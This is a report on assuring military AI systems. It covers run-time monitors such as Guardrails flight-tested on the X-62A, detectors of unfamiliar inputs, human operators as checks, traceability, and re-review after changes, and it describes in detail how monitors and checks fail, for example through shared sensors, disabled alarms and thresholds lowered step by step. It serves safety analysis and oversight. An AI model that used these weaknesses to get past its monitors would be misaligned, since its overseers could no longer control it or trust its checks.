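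The US Air Force has flown one such system since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft by Hobbs and Li's count. It contains no machine learning and supervises a human, so its record is evidence for the general design but doesn't show how well that design would work when supervising a neural network.

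A monitor of this kind needs three things, which Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, set out for their own system, Guardrails:

- a model of how the aircraft moves;
- a limit in the form of a number that stays positive while the aircraft is safe, such as its height above a minimum altitude;
- a backup manoeuvre that takes the aircraft to a condition it can safely stay in.

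It isn't enough to check that the aircraft is inside the limit now, because it may be heading for the boundary too fast to turn away. Guardrails therefore predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began the backup manoeuvre immediately. It takes the smallest safety margin along that path, m, and mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βm)

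The constant β sets how early the system intervenes. With β at 1, a margin of 2 gives λ = 0.14, so the pilot's command dominates. A margin of 0.1 gives λ = 0.90, and at zero margin the backup has full control.

Mixing commands makes for a smoother flight than switching suddenly, but it only works for commands that can vary by degree. A robot can't partly release a package and a launcher can't partly fire a missile, so the monitor has to either allow or block those commands.

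#### How early the monitor has to act

The backup manoeuvre in the flight tests was a level turn through 180 degrees. The radius of such a turn is V² ÷ (g × tan φ), where V is the speed, g is the acceleration of gravity and φ is the angle of bank. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is

200² ÷ (9.81 × 1.73) ≈ 2,360 metres.

An aircraft flying straight at a boundary therefore has to start turning almost 2.4 kilometres before it. If detecting the problem and rolling into the turn take three seconds, the aircraft covers up to another 600 metres, so it needs about 3 kilometres in total. At twice the speed, the turn radius is four times as large and the total is more than 10 kilometres. A monitor that used the 3-kilometre distance for the faster aircraft would act too late, even if its code ran perfectly.

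The same calculation shows which data are critical to the monitor: the aircraft's position and speed, the location of the boundary, and the time of each measurement. If the monitor gets the aircraft's position from the same GPS receiver as the controller it supervises, a false position can lead the aircraft across the boundary while the monitor calculates a safe margin.

#### When the fallback is unsafe too

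A mathematical guarantee for a backup manoeuvre holds only if the aircraft starts from a state in which that manoeuvre works. Singletary and colleagues used a turn that assumes the aircraft is upright, and their model leaves out wind. The manoeuvre also protects only against the hazards included in the formula. A turn away from forbidden airspace could lead into another aircraft unless the monitor tracks other aircraft too. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) concludes that significant research is still needed to develop suitable backup controllers and the sets of safe states they depend on.

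The robots have an easy fallback, which is to keep the package locked and walk back, but many weapons have no equivalent. A missile that aborts after launch still has to land, and a ship that holds its fire may be hit. For these systems, the analyst should give the fallback its own rows in the hazard table and list the conditions under which it is the more dangerous choice. If no action is safe in some situation, the program has to prevent that situation earlier, for example by allowing launch only if there is an empty area where the missile can fall.

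### Flight tests on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified to test autonomous flight. Singletary and colleagues worked with the Air Force's Test Pilot School to fly Guardrails on it five times between 9 and 20 September 2024, and completed 14 test points. An AI can fly the aircraft, but in these tests a human pilot flew it and was told to try to break the limits.

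In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between those altitudes. In others, the pilot flew towards a virtual fence and kept rolling towards it while the system held the aircraft parallel to the fence. The hardest tests combined the fence with a minimum altitude and a limit of 4 g. When the pilot pulled up hard in these tests, the system allowed the climb but held the commanded force at 4 g.

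Singletary and colleagues report a success rate of 100 percent, although the measured force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The system limited the commanded force, but the aircraft overshot the command because its response was more complicated than the simplified model. A small overshoot may not matter to a healthy pilot, but a comparable error at the edge of a no-strike area could. Designers can correct this by setting the enforced limit some distance inside the real one or by using a better model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits because the designers had chosen to leave the pilot some control there.

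The tests are good evidence that a monitor can restrain a determined human on a real fighter, but weak evidence of how often it would fail. Even if the 14 test points had been a random sample of future flights, 14 successes would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 19 percent. The case for the system depends much more on the mathematics and on how well the model matches the aircraft. Singletary also runs a company that sells this kind of safety technology, which is a reason to have the tests repeated independently.

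The 2024 paper on collision avoidance and geofencing tested a related filter on a simulated X-62A flown by a neural network. After tuning, the filter kept the simulated aircraft within its limits. Tuning until the violations stop is normal engineering, but the tuned filter then needs to be checked on scenarios not used in the tuning.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes how a flight test of a neural network and its monitor could limit risk. The network flies one aircraft in a two-aircraft formation, only in daylight, with a safety pilot ready to take control at any time. The plan tests the monitor with a scripted controller as well as with the network. This is a sensible step for any program, because a script can produce a dangerous command on demand, whereas testers might wait months for the network to produce one.

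### Limits on outputs and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Speed limits, geofences and no-strike areas all apply to what the aircraft does, and their great practical advantage is that someone can write them down. For example, a tester can place a delivery robot one metre inside its delivery area and then one metre outside it, and see whether its lock responds correctly, without knowing anything about the network.

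These limits depend on the data behind them. If a no-strike list has an embassy's old address, it protects the old building and leaves the embassy unprotected. The limits also can't detect a wrong choice that stays within bounds. For example, a geofence can't distinguish the recipient from a bystander on the same pavement.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are meant to fill this gap by raising an alarm when an image differs too much from the network's training data. The National Academies recommend one for each learned component, and a separate detector that checks whether the whole system is still within its operating conditions. They warn that both kinds will make mistakes.

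The detector can miss unfamiliar inputs because it usually compares the network's internal features, and a network develops features only for the differences that its training task requires. Suppose every person in the robots' synthetic pictures is walking upright. The task then doesn't require the network to represent posture, so a person in a wheelchair may produce ordinary internal values, which the detector won't flag.

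It is also hard to measure how often a detector misses unfamiliar pictures. Engineers can withhold some kinds of unfamiliar picture from training, measure the misses on those, and estimate how the rate falls as they add more kinds to the training data. But the estimate holds only if the withheld kinds resemble the surprises the system will meet, and the National Academies point out that nobody can check this before deployment. A detector that catches 95 percent of test pictures of snow might catch hardly any pictures of wheelchairs. A program should therefore report its own miss rate for each kind of unfamiliar picture, and not adopt a rate from someone else's benchmark.

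Detecting that the robot has left its operating conditions is easier when ordinary instruments can do it. A clock and a light meter can show that it is dark, and a rain sensor can detect rain. If a second network has to detect fog from the camera, the program has added another learned component, which scores at least 1 on the AI Type test. If its index is 1, it would need the same impossible code analysis as the first network.

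Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would miss the robots' main hazard, which is that the network chooses the wrong person. The network may choose a lookalike in daylight on a dry pavement, even though it learned from pictures of that kind. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, argues that such detection is also a poor guide to how a model will perform on the flagged inputs, since performance tends to fall gradually as inputs become less familiar. He finds detection most useful where the system can hand over to a human, and less useful as automation increases.

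False alarms further limit the detector's usefulness. Suppose 10 of 1,000 deliveries involve an unfamiliar scene, and the detector catches 9 of them but also raises an alarm in 5 percent of the other 990. The operator receives about 50 false alarms and 9 correct ones. Hobbs and Li cite research in which frequent false alarms led people to switch systems off, and a study of the F-16 system in which a pilot expected a single mistake to have the same effect. The analyst should find out who can disable a monitor and whether the robot still releases packages once it is disabled.

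### The human check as a component

An analyst can assess an operator in much the same way as a sensor or a lock. The analyst asks how much time the operator has, what information the operator has besides what the AI provides, and whether the operator can actually stop the action.

Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, add an operator to the delivery robots. Their table lists each task, who or what performs it, and how a human could observe, predict and direct it. The operator's screen has seven functions, including taking manual control, checking the recipient visually, cancelling a delivery and aborting the mission.

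The screen gives the operator authority to stop, but the information is weaker than it looks because the operator checks the recipient's identity "as seen by the robot". If rain on the lens blurs a stranger's profile enough to mislead the network, the operator sees the same blurred profile. The operator may still notice something the network missed, such as the wrong clothes, but can't recover detail the camera didn't record.

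Whether the operator has enough time depends on what happens if they do nothing. Hobbs and Li distinguish a human in the loop, whose approval the system needs before it acts, from a human on the loop, who supervises while the system acts by itself. Nagy and Miller's operator is on the loop when checking identity. If the network first reports the recipient from 6 metres away and the robot walks at 1.2 metres per second, the operator has five seconds to object. If the radio link fails during those seconds, the robot hands over the package. Keeping the lock shut until the operator approves is a small design change that makes the check much stronger, because a failed link or a slow operator then leads only to a late or failed delivery.

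The screen also creates new hazards. It lets the operator change who receives the package and alter the success threshold for choosing a recipient. A tired operator could lower the threshold to get a delivery finished. Nagy and Miller recognise that people may introduce errors, and they propose proper training. Code that lets the operator raise the threshold during a mission but never lower it would be more dependable than training.

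Nagy and Miller write that without confidence in how the algorithm handles real conditions, "final approval authority is meaningless". Their own example hardly meets this demanding standard. They suggest that an evaluator could rate one of the planner's algorithms as having relatively low criticality, because a user can look at its statistics, rerun it or correct its data. This shows that users have the opportunity to notice an error, but the paper includes no trial of whether they do.

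#### Taking over in a crisis

A check that returns control to a person can also fail because that person may be unprepared to take over. *Weapons Systems Safety when Deploying AI Technology* (Berzins, 2021) summarises a year of research at the Naval Postgraduate School, which found that autopilot accidents in aircraft and cars had a major cause in common. The automation met conditions it couldn't handle and gave control to someone who did not understand the situation. Students on the project then found Navy examples, and noticed that supervisors' skills decline because they seldom operate the system by hand.

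Berzins recommends that supervisors practise emergency recovery while the autopilot handles routine operation, and that the system warn them early when conditions become unusual, so that there is time to bring the most experienced pilot to the controls. But an early warning requires a detector of unfamiliar conditions, and so has all the weaknesses of such detectors. Berzins lists how to provide these warnings as an open research question.

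#### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good recommendations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested both in a survey experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and a demographically similar sample of the public from several countries. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgement than the public sample, and their trust in AI decision aids was better calibrated.

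This is encouraging, because it suggests that military education and experience with AI can help, but it falls far short of showing that an operator will catch a wrong target. The cadets answered a survey, whereas an air defence crew may have a minute to decide, as the Patriot crew did in 2003. Hobbs and Li note that operators may rely on automation more when their workload is high, which is when a military check matters most. The comparison with the public also doesn't show how many errors either group would miss in operation. A program that needs that number has to measure it with its own operators and screen, under realistic time pressure.

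#### A scale for pilots' interventions

Flight tests can supply some of this evidence if testers record every time a human steps in. Joslin, a former military test pilot, proposes a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale for aircraft with AI (Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2025). The tester rates each intervention by what it prevented and by whether the pilot could use an existing procedure or had to adapt or invent one.

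| Level | What the intervention prevented | Existing procedure | Improvised procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Emergency | Major damage to the aircraft, serious injury or death | 5 | 6 |
| 2. Abnormal | Minor damage or minor injury | 3 | 4 |
| 1. Normal | Inconvenience only | 1 | 2 |

Suppose an AI pilot descends towards a ridge and the safety pilot pulls up. The rating is 5 if the flight manual covers the recovery and 6 if the safety pilot has to improvise one. The distinction is useful because a less experienced operator might not think of the improvised recovery.

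The scale is one author's proposal, and it is an incomplete measure of the human check because it records only the errors that pilots acted on. A flight without interventions may mean that the AI made no mistakes or that the pilot overlooked some. As Defense Acquisition Magazine explains, testers also have to validate each intervention afterwards, because a pilot may override an AI that was right and make the flight less safe. To calculate the share of AI errors that pilots catch, testers would also have to search the recordings for errors that pilots missed.

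### What a check is worth

Nagy and Miller use the example of a model that is right 90 percent of the time when it distinguishes a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower. Suppose the robots' network is also wrong in 10 percent of deliveries, and an operator catches 90 percent of its errors. The share of deliveries that still go wrong is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1 percent.

This assumes that the operator is equally likely to catch every error. Now suppose half the errors come from the camera, which the operator also relies on, and the operator never catches those. The other half get through one time in ten:

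0.05 + (0.05 × 0.10) = 0.055, or 5.5 percent.

In 1,000 deliveries, 55 strangers receive a package instead of 10. Training the operator to catch 99 percent of the errors that don't come from the camera would only reduce the rate of wrong deliveries from 5.5 to 5.05 percent. Adding a second camera that made the camera errors as easy to catch as the others would bring it back to 1 percent. Spending on an independent source of information can therefore prevent far more wrong deliveries than spending on making the operator more vigilant.

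A program's tests can easily leave out the operator errors that share a cause with the network's errors. If testers show the operator sharp photographs of the wrong person, the operator may catch 90 percent of them, and the testers will report 90 percent as the catch rate. To include the shared errors, testers need to use wet lenses, failed infrared detectors and wrong mission files in about the proportions they expect in use.

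The car industry's safety grades include the same condition. Lohn explains that engineers can meet the highest automotive safety level with two components that each meet a level two steps lower, but only if the components are properly independent and redundant.

#### How many tests a claim needs

The limit that applied to the recognition network's test pictures also applies to checks. If a check catches 300 errors without a miss, this supports only the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that its miss rate is below about 1 percent, because a check with a 1 percent miss rate would still catch 300 errors in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). With one miss in 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 percent. To support a miss rate below 0.1 percent, the check needs to catch about 3,000 errors without a miss.

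Testers need to count errors rather than deliveries, so if the network is wrong in 1 percent of deliveries, they would have to watch about 30,000 deliveries to see 300 errors. They will normally have to create the errors instead, with actors who resemble the recipient or with a script that sends false recognition signals. Operators who know that errors are coming will pay closer attention than usual, so the planted errors should be rare and unannounced, which makes the test long.

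The unit used to count failures also matters. Lohn calculates that a classifier judging ten pictures a second would have to be right 99.999997 percent of the time to fail only once in 1,000 hours, a rate he associates with one of aviation's least demanding levels. The calculation counts every misjudged picture as a failure. A check that acts once per delivery, like the lock, is much easier to test than one that judges every picture.

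The 90 percent catch rate assumed for the operator means an error rate of 0.1, the highest in the range that the Air Force test centre cites for people doing safety-critical work.

### Do the robots earn category 3?

The following table compares four possible checks on the recognition function with the network's own thread.

| Check | What it shares with the network | Wrong delivery it can miss |
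|---|---|---|
| Operator who watches the robot's camera | Lens, sensor and calibration | A stranger whose blurred profile resembles the recipient's |
| Lock with a code that only the recipient carries | Nothing, if it has its own processor and power | A stranger takes the box after the recipient has opened the lock |
| Lock that stays shut outside the delivery area | The recipient's location in the mission file | A stranger inside the area |
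| Detector of unfamiliar pictures | Camera, and usually the training pictures | An ordinary-looking lookalike |

The code lock's effectiveness depends on how it opens. A lock that opens by radio whenever the recipient's device is nearby may open while the robot is offering the box to somebody else two metres away. A keypad on the box avoids this because the person entering the code has to stand in front of it.

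Category 3 requires several independent mechanisms against each hazardous condition, so the analyst has to check each condition separately. When the picture is clear and the network picks a lookalike, both the operator and the keypad lock can prevent the handover. When rain has blurred the picture, the operator sees the same blurred picture, so only the lock can prevent it. The delivery area and the detector don't make up for the loss of the operator's check, since the stranger may be inside the area and may look ordinary.

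An operator and a coded lock therefore do not move the recognition function into category 3 if the operator relies only on the robot's camera. The function stays in category 2, and its index remains 1. This is stricter than the grade the safeguards might get from a drawing that shows them as separate boxes.

The program could close the gap by giving the operator a separate source, such as a camera on the other robot or a phone call in which the recipient describes where they are standing. The lock would also have to stay shut until the operator approved each handover, and the tests would have to include errors caused by rain. With those changes, category 3 and an index of 2 are defensible. If the lock opens wrongly once in 1,000 attempts and fails independently of the rest, the estimated rate of wrong deliveries falls from about 1 in 18,000 with the shared camera to 1 in 100,000 with the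 separate source.

If the robots represent guided weapons, the strongest check disappears, because the target won't enter a code. An operator with a second sensor might still catch a wrong choice, and a no-strike list would protect the places on it. But the operator is the only check left for a bystander outside those places, so the function belongs in category 2 at best.

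## Reviewing the result and repeating it after changes

A reviewer has to decide whether the program found every function that can kill and every element those functions need. The reviewer should not have taken part in the analysis and will mostly rely on documents, so the program needs to keep one file that an outsider can follow.

### What the file should contain

| Part of the file | What it contains | Example for the robots' recognition function |
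|---|---|---|
| Function list | Every function, including those the analyst judged harmless, with the reason | Critical, because a wrong choice can kill |
| Severity | The worst credible outcome and the events that lead to it | Catastrophic: a bystander takes the package and dies |
| Control category and index | Each check that supports the grade, with the time and information available to it | Category 2, index 1: an operator sees the robot's own camera, and a keypad locks the package |
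| Use of AI | Whether the function depends on AI, why, and whether AI helped to write, tune or test it | Nobody can write rules for every view of the recipient |
| Run-time trace | The chain from the harm back to the sensors and mission data, with versions | Arms, release command, score, model file, camera |
| Development trace | The chain from the model file back to its training run, data, labels and cameras | Model file by hash, training set by version |
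| Open assumptions | Anything the analysis relies on that nobody has confirmed, with an owner | The operator has at least five seconds to object |
| Accepted risks | Who accepted each risk, on what evidence and until when | A High risk, because nobody can analyse the network's code |

Harmless functions belong on the list because a reviewer otherwise can't tell whether somebody judged a function harmless or forgot it.

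The owner of an assumption should be someone who can act if it turns out to be false. Whether the operator has five seconds depends on the robot's walking speed and the distance at which it recognises people, so the engineer who controls those settings should own that assumption. The operator could only report having run out of time. Each assumption also needs a warning sign, such as a log entry whenever the operator had less than five seconds.

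Much of the development trace can come from documents the developers already write. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends model cards, which describe a model's type, intended uses and known weaknesses, and data cards, which describe where the training data came from and how developers processed it. A model card can't show what an error would do in a particular system, so Britain's Defence AI Centre also wants system cards, according to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, an account of the centre's 2026 handbook for AI practitioners. For AI from outside suppliers, The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* offers a system card template that includes the supply chain.

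A recent Pentagon rule could help reviewers identify AI that was used in development but left no trace in the product. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that an instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. A human must also review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functionality. From such a record, a reviewer could learn that the same language model wrote the robots' switching function and its tests.

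### A reviewer's tests

A reviewer can test the trace by picking a hazard without warning and watching the program's staff follow it to a dataset version. If the hazard is that a bystander receives the package at night, the staff go from the robot's arms to the release command, the recognition score and the model file, then use the file's hash to find the training run and version 7 of the training set. The trace has failed if they answer "the night pictures" and can't say which version. The reviewer should also calculate the hash of the model file on a robot in the hangar, because the copy in the office may be different.

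In this case, the reviewer might find that every night picture came from a simulator and that nobody compared the simulator's lighting with real streets. The trace is complete, but it reveals an assumption that the simulated lighting is realistic, which should be on the list.

The reviewer should do this for every function with an index of 1. In a large system, the reviewer can check a random sample of the remaining traces. If one trace in ten is broken, a sample of 29 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one broken trace (1 − 0.9²⁹).

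The reviewer should also pick a dataset or a piece of mission data and follow it forward to every function it affects. For the robots, a good choice is the recipient's location in the mission file. The planner uses it to set the waypoints, the switching function uses it to start the network, and a lock that stays shut outside the delivery area would use it too. A wrong address would therefore send the robot to the wrong street, start the search and unlock the package there. An analyst who worked backwards from each function might have listed the lock as a safeguard against a bad route, without noticing that both depend on the same address.

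The reviewer finds untraced critical functions mostly by comparing lists. They check the critical functions against the traces, then the traces against the model files and software libraries on the robot. A model file that appears in no trace may be left over from a test, or it may belong to a function that nobody listed.

To test a claim that a check is independent of the AI, the reviewer compares their traces and looks for shared elements. One engineer may write "navigation receiver" and another "time source" for the same GPS unit, so the reviewer should compare part numbers, datasets and suppliers. The reviewer should also look for people who appear in both traces, because an entry that an analyst added to a database can't confirm that analyst's work, as in the Belgrade bombing.

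### Changes that reopen the analysis

| Change | What may no longer be true | Where to start again |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model still handles the cases it used to get right | Development trace, then old and new tests |
| New sensor | The live pictures resemble the training pictures | Both traces |
| Moved threshold | Wrong choices are as rare as the tests showed | Tests at the new value |
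| New theatre | The weather, buildings and people match the operating conditions | Failure table |
| Supplier's model update | The project's tests apply to the model in use | Development trace, as for a new model |
| Learning in service | The model in use is the one the reviewers saw | Limits on learning, and a schedule of repeat tests |
| New processor or operating system | Results arrive on time and match the earlier ones | Run-time trace |
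| New user or procedure | Somebody has the time and information to catch an error | Control category |

The forward trace shows how much of the analysis the program has to repeat after a change. If a new camera feeds only the recognition network and the operator's screen, the program does not have to repeat the analysis of the timing component.

Retraining can make a model more dangerous even when it makes fewer errors overall. Suppose the old recognition network was wrong on 20 of 1,000 test pictures and the new one is wrong on 12. If the old network got 9 of those 12 right, and all 9 show people in rain, the robots have become less safe in rain. The UK Ministry of Defence's main directive on military AI, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), therefore requires tests of existing as well as new behaviour after an update. Testers should compare the two models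 picture by picture, because the totals would hide the loss.

A change to the threshold is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the model file's hash. If 4 of 1,000 lookalikes score above 0.9 and 15 score above 0.8, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 makes the robot nearly four times as likely to accept a lookalike. Staff might also lower it in five steps of 0.02, each too small to seem worth a review. The program should therefore compare every new version with the last reviewed version, not with the one just before it.

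A good result may no longer hold when a system moves to a new theatre, even if the equipment stays the same. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, give the example of a vision system that was trained mostly on desert terrain and struggles in jungle. New training data can create the same mismatch. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) reports that Britain agreed in August 2026 to train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. Such data may be far more realistic than a simulation, but a model trained on it still needs new tests before anyone uses it in a different climate or against different vehicles.

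Supplier updates need to be managed partly through the contract. A supplier that hosts the model may replace it overnight. The contract should require notice of each update and allow the program to keep the old version until it has tested the new one. Browne and Bailey warn that without suitable data rights, the military may end up with an opaque model it can't update or inspect.

Learning in service is the hardest change to review because it has no clear date. The robots' timing component keeps updating as they walk. If those updates alter its weights, the development trace leads to a file that is no longer in use. The US Department of Defense tells testers to account for such changes over time and to repeat their tests for the worst case as well as the average. For a safety-critical function, it is simpler to let a copy learn while the reviewed version stays on the robot until the copy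 has passed the tests.

### When the model stays the same

A function's grade can also rise while its model stays the same. Suppose a detector examines drone pictures of 100,000 vehicles a day, of which 20 are missile launchers. It finds 18 of the launchers and wrongly marks 0.1 percent of the other vehicles, or about 100. Analysts then have a day to check about 118 vehicles instead of 100,000. They use other sources and confirm every target themselves. The program calls the detector influential, which gives it an index of 3, though a cautious reviewer would insist on category 3 and an index of 2.

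A year later, a unit asks for the detector's results to go straight to a weapon crew. The crew has twenty seconds to decide and sees only the picture the detector used. The detector now belongs in category 2 at best, so its index is 1. Later still, engineers connect it to a weapon that fires by itself, which puts it in category 1 but leaves its index at 1.

The index therefore reached its most demanding value before anyone connected the detector to a weapon. The only change at that point may have been a new address on a data link or a new line in a procedure. Engineers who track only hardware and software versions might miss such a change, so the program also has to track who receives each output and what they do with it.

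The detector's error rates were acceptable for sorting pictures. If the weapon fired at every marked vehicle, it would hit about 100 wrong vehicles for every 18 launchers. Raising the detector's threshold might reduce this to one wrong vehicle and 10 launchers a day, but those rates would be measured on the analysts' pictures and might not hold for the weapon's own camera.

Under the earlier grade, an index of 3, the program did not have to analyse the detector's design or code, and that work was left undone. Some elements that hardly mattered before, such as the clock, are now critical.

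Existing rules partly cover this case. The UK Ministry of Defence requires developers and users to reassess how people control a system and who is accountable for it when the context of use changes. It also requires the risk owner to have information on a model's assumptions, known errors and operating conditions before anyone reuses it. In the United States, autonomous weapons go through one review before formal development and another before fielding. These reviews should apply to a weapon that fires by itself, but they may not apply to the earlier stage, when a crew still decides whether to fire.

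Kainos (2024), an IT company that worked with Britain's defence science laboratory on AI ethics, acknowledges that its own method for finding risks has the same limit. Users of the method have to revisit their work if the AI later becomes part of a wider system that nobody foresaw.

Reuse is likely to become more common. MeriTalk reports that the September 2026 instruction makes reuse the default for Pentagon software and requires the department's components to share their custom-developed code, with some exemptions. Reuse can improve safety because code that many programs have tested may have fewer bugs than new code. But the control grade applies to a particular use, so each new user has to determine it again.

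### Monitoring and ownership of risk

A UK Ministry of Defence directive requires programs to monitor, at an appropriate rate, both the AI's performance and the environment in which it operates. It does not specify an interval for either.

Monitoring performance alone is a slow way to detect a rise in rare errors. Suppose the robots' rate of wrong deliveries triples from 1 to 3 percent. After 100 deliveries there is still about a 5 percent chance that they have made no mistake (0.97¹⁰⁰), and any mistake may have killed somebody. A program can detect the rise sooner, and without a death, by counting how often the operator or the lock stops a handover. It can also check rain, light and crowds against the operating conditions before each walk.

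If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, the Ministry's directive requires staff to withdraw it until the appropriate officials have reviewed it. Each major part of the Ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer for this and other duties, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. When an AI system moves from one organisation to another, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. This rule would help with the reused detector only if the analysts and the weapon crew came under different officers.

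In the UK, the seriousness of a project's ethical risks determines who approves it. The Ministry of Defence sends critical and severe risks to a top civil servant or to ministers, and major ones to a defence-wide committee, while lesser risks stay within the organisation. The rating assumes that the measures against the risk are in place and working as intended, so it can be too low if two checks share a camera. For the robots, the estimated rate of wrong deliveries was 1 in 100,000 with independent checks but about 1 in 18,000 with a shared camera. A program that overlooked the shared camera could therefore send the decision to too junior an official.

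Many of the directive's rules use the word "must", but its cover note calls it an "aiming point" and allows organisations that can't yet comply to plan how they will. The Ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. A program should check for a version newer than 1.1 before citing the directive.

Under the American guidebook, testers describe a system's abilities, limits and risks, but accountability for its use is not part of their job. The test strategy should include ways to detect unwanted behaviour and to assess how operators can switch the system off. A June 2026 copy of the *Policies and Guides Change Log*, kept by the Pentagon's acquisition university (DAU), listed no newer edition of the guidebook.

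*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-phase process for the Pentagon's AI office: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. Developers state what the system must achieve without unacceptable risk, support that claim with evidence, and write a plan for keeping the evidence valid. The system counts as assured when the people concerned have enough confidence in the claim and have accepted the argument for it.

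Kapusta and colleagues make that status depend on continued work, including new validation at intervals or after particular events. The same principle is useful for the file on the robots: if the scheduled tests are missed, the approval should lapse without anyone having to prove that the robots have become dangerous. The paper is a March 2025 proposal, so a program should ask the AI office which version it now uses.

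### The commander's check

Even an up-to-date file may not fit a particular mission. *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Coronado and colleagues, 2024), a presentation from a Navy research centre in which Nagy took part, starts from the fact that commanders decide whether to use a learned model. It proposes combining an AMLAS safety argument with the level-of-rigor tasks, so that a commander can ask whether the argument still holds.

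Suppose the robots' safety case covers quiet streets in daylight, and a commander wants to send them through a crowded market at night. The commander might ask the following questions.

- *Is this environment within the range of the training data?* Only partly, because all the night pictures are synthetic and few show crowds.
- *Does another argument allow for the difference?* The keypad lock works equally well in the dark, but the operator sees less.
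- *Could more data settle the matter?* Staff could walk a robot through the market with an empty box for several nights and count its mistakes.
- *Did the developers work with enough rigor, and does any weakness undermine the argument?* If nobody measured the finished training set, the claim that it covers night scenes has little support.
- *Would more monitoring help?* A second camera would give the operator another view.

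The commander might then postpone the delivery, or allow it only with the lock and a second camera. Asking these questions is better than asking whether the robots are "approved", because the answers show which part of the argument has failed and what would fix it.

The questions are hard to answer. Lange and colleagues present no trial with commanders, and engineers can't reliably determine with existing methods whether a network's training covered a new scene. Before deployment, engineers should turn the safety case into a short list of things a unit can observe, such as the light level, the number of people per street and the camera model. A commander under pressure may still send the robots against the list's guidance, but the decision and the commander's name will then be on record.

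### Speed and risk thresholds

These reviews take time, and governments want AI in use quickly. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026), the head of Britain's armed forces argued that AI will transform defence at least as much as the internet and cloud computing did, and announced a Rapid AI Delivery Task Force. In December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* called responsible and rapid use of AI critical to Britain's ability to deter and defeat its adversaries. On this view, delay also leads to deaths, because soldiers have to fight with worse tools than their opponents.

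People can want faster programs without wanting less scrutiny. Kapusta and colleagues argue that programs move slowly partly because nobody knows what evidence they need, so clear requirements would speed them up. This is plausible for the robots, since developers can easily record each label's history only while the labelling is under way.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, think the pressure is lowering the standard itself. They are at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who developed early methods of risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr held that in a democracy, engineers estimate a risk and society decides through its institutions how much of it to tolerate. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million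 people.

According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies and some AI safety organisations now make that decision themselves and cite an arms race with China to justify accepting more risk. Khlaaf and West call the result "safety revisionism", in which established terms such as "safety case" are still used but refer to weaker evidence. They also argue that weaker thresholds would harm national security, because adversaries could exploit unreliable systems.

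In practice, the two sides differ over whether to judge an AI system against human performance. The UK Ministry of Defence lets a program argue that an AI system carries no more risk than the technology or human decision it replaces. Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a measure because AI fails in different and unpredictable ways. Suppose analysts mistake 2 percent of harmless vehicles for launchers and a detector mistakes only 1 percent. If buses make up 1 percent of harmless vehicles, the detector could have half the analysts' error rate and still mistake every bus for a launcher.

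This is a good reason to compare errors by type, but a weak reason to stop comparing the detector with the analysts. If the detector made fewer mistakes than the analysts with every kind of vehicle, including buses and ambulances, refusing to use it would leave more people in danger.

Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) describes Asgard, a British program meant to help find and strike targets faster, and reports critics' warnings that faster decisions will inevitably kill more civilians. That outcome isn't inevitable, since a faster system could also leave more time for checking. But if commanders use the time they save to attack more targets, a constant error rate will produce more wrong strikes. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that recent reforms have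 made British procurement faster without necessarily dealing with what is different about AI.

The charge that risk thresholds are falling is partly right. MIL-STD-882E still has the same severity categories, and officials still have to accept the risks. But Kapusta and colleagues judge acceptable risk partly by operational requirements, and the British directive allows trade-offs between ethical risk and military effectiveness. Either approach could let a program tolerate more risk because it needs the system sooner.

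A reviewer can check whether the program loosened its error limit to fit the test results by comparing the limit it set before testing with the one it accepted afterwards. If the limit for the robots was one wrong delivery in 100,000 and became one in 10,000 after the tests, the file should name the official who approved the change and give a reason other than the test results.
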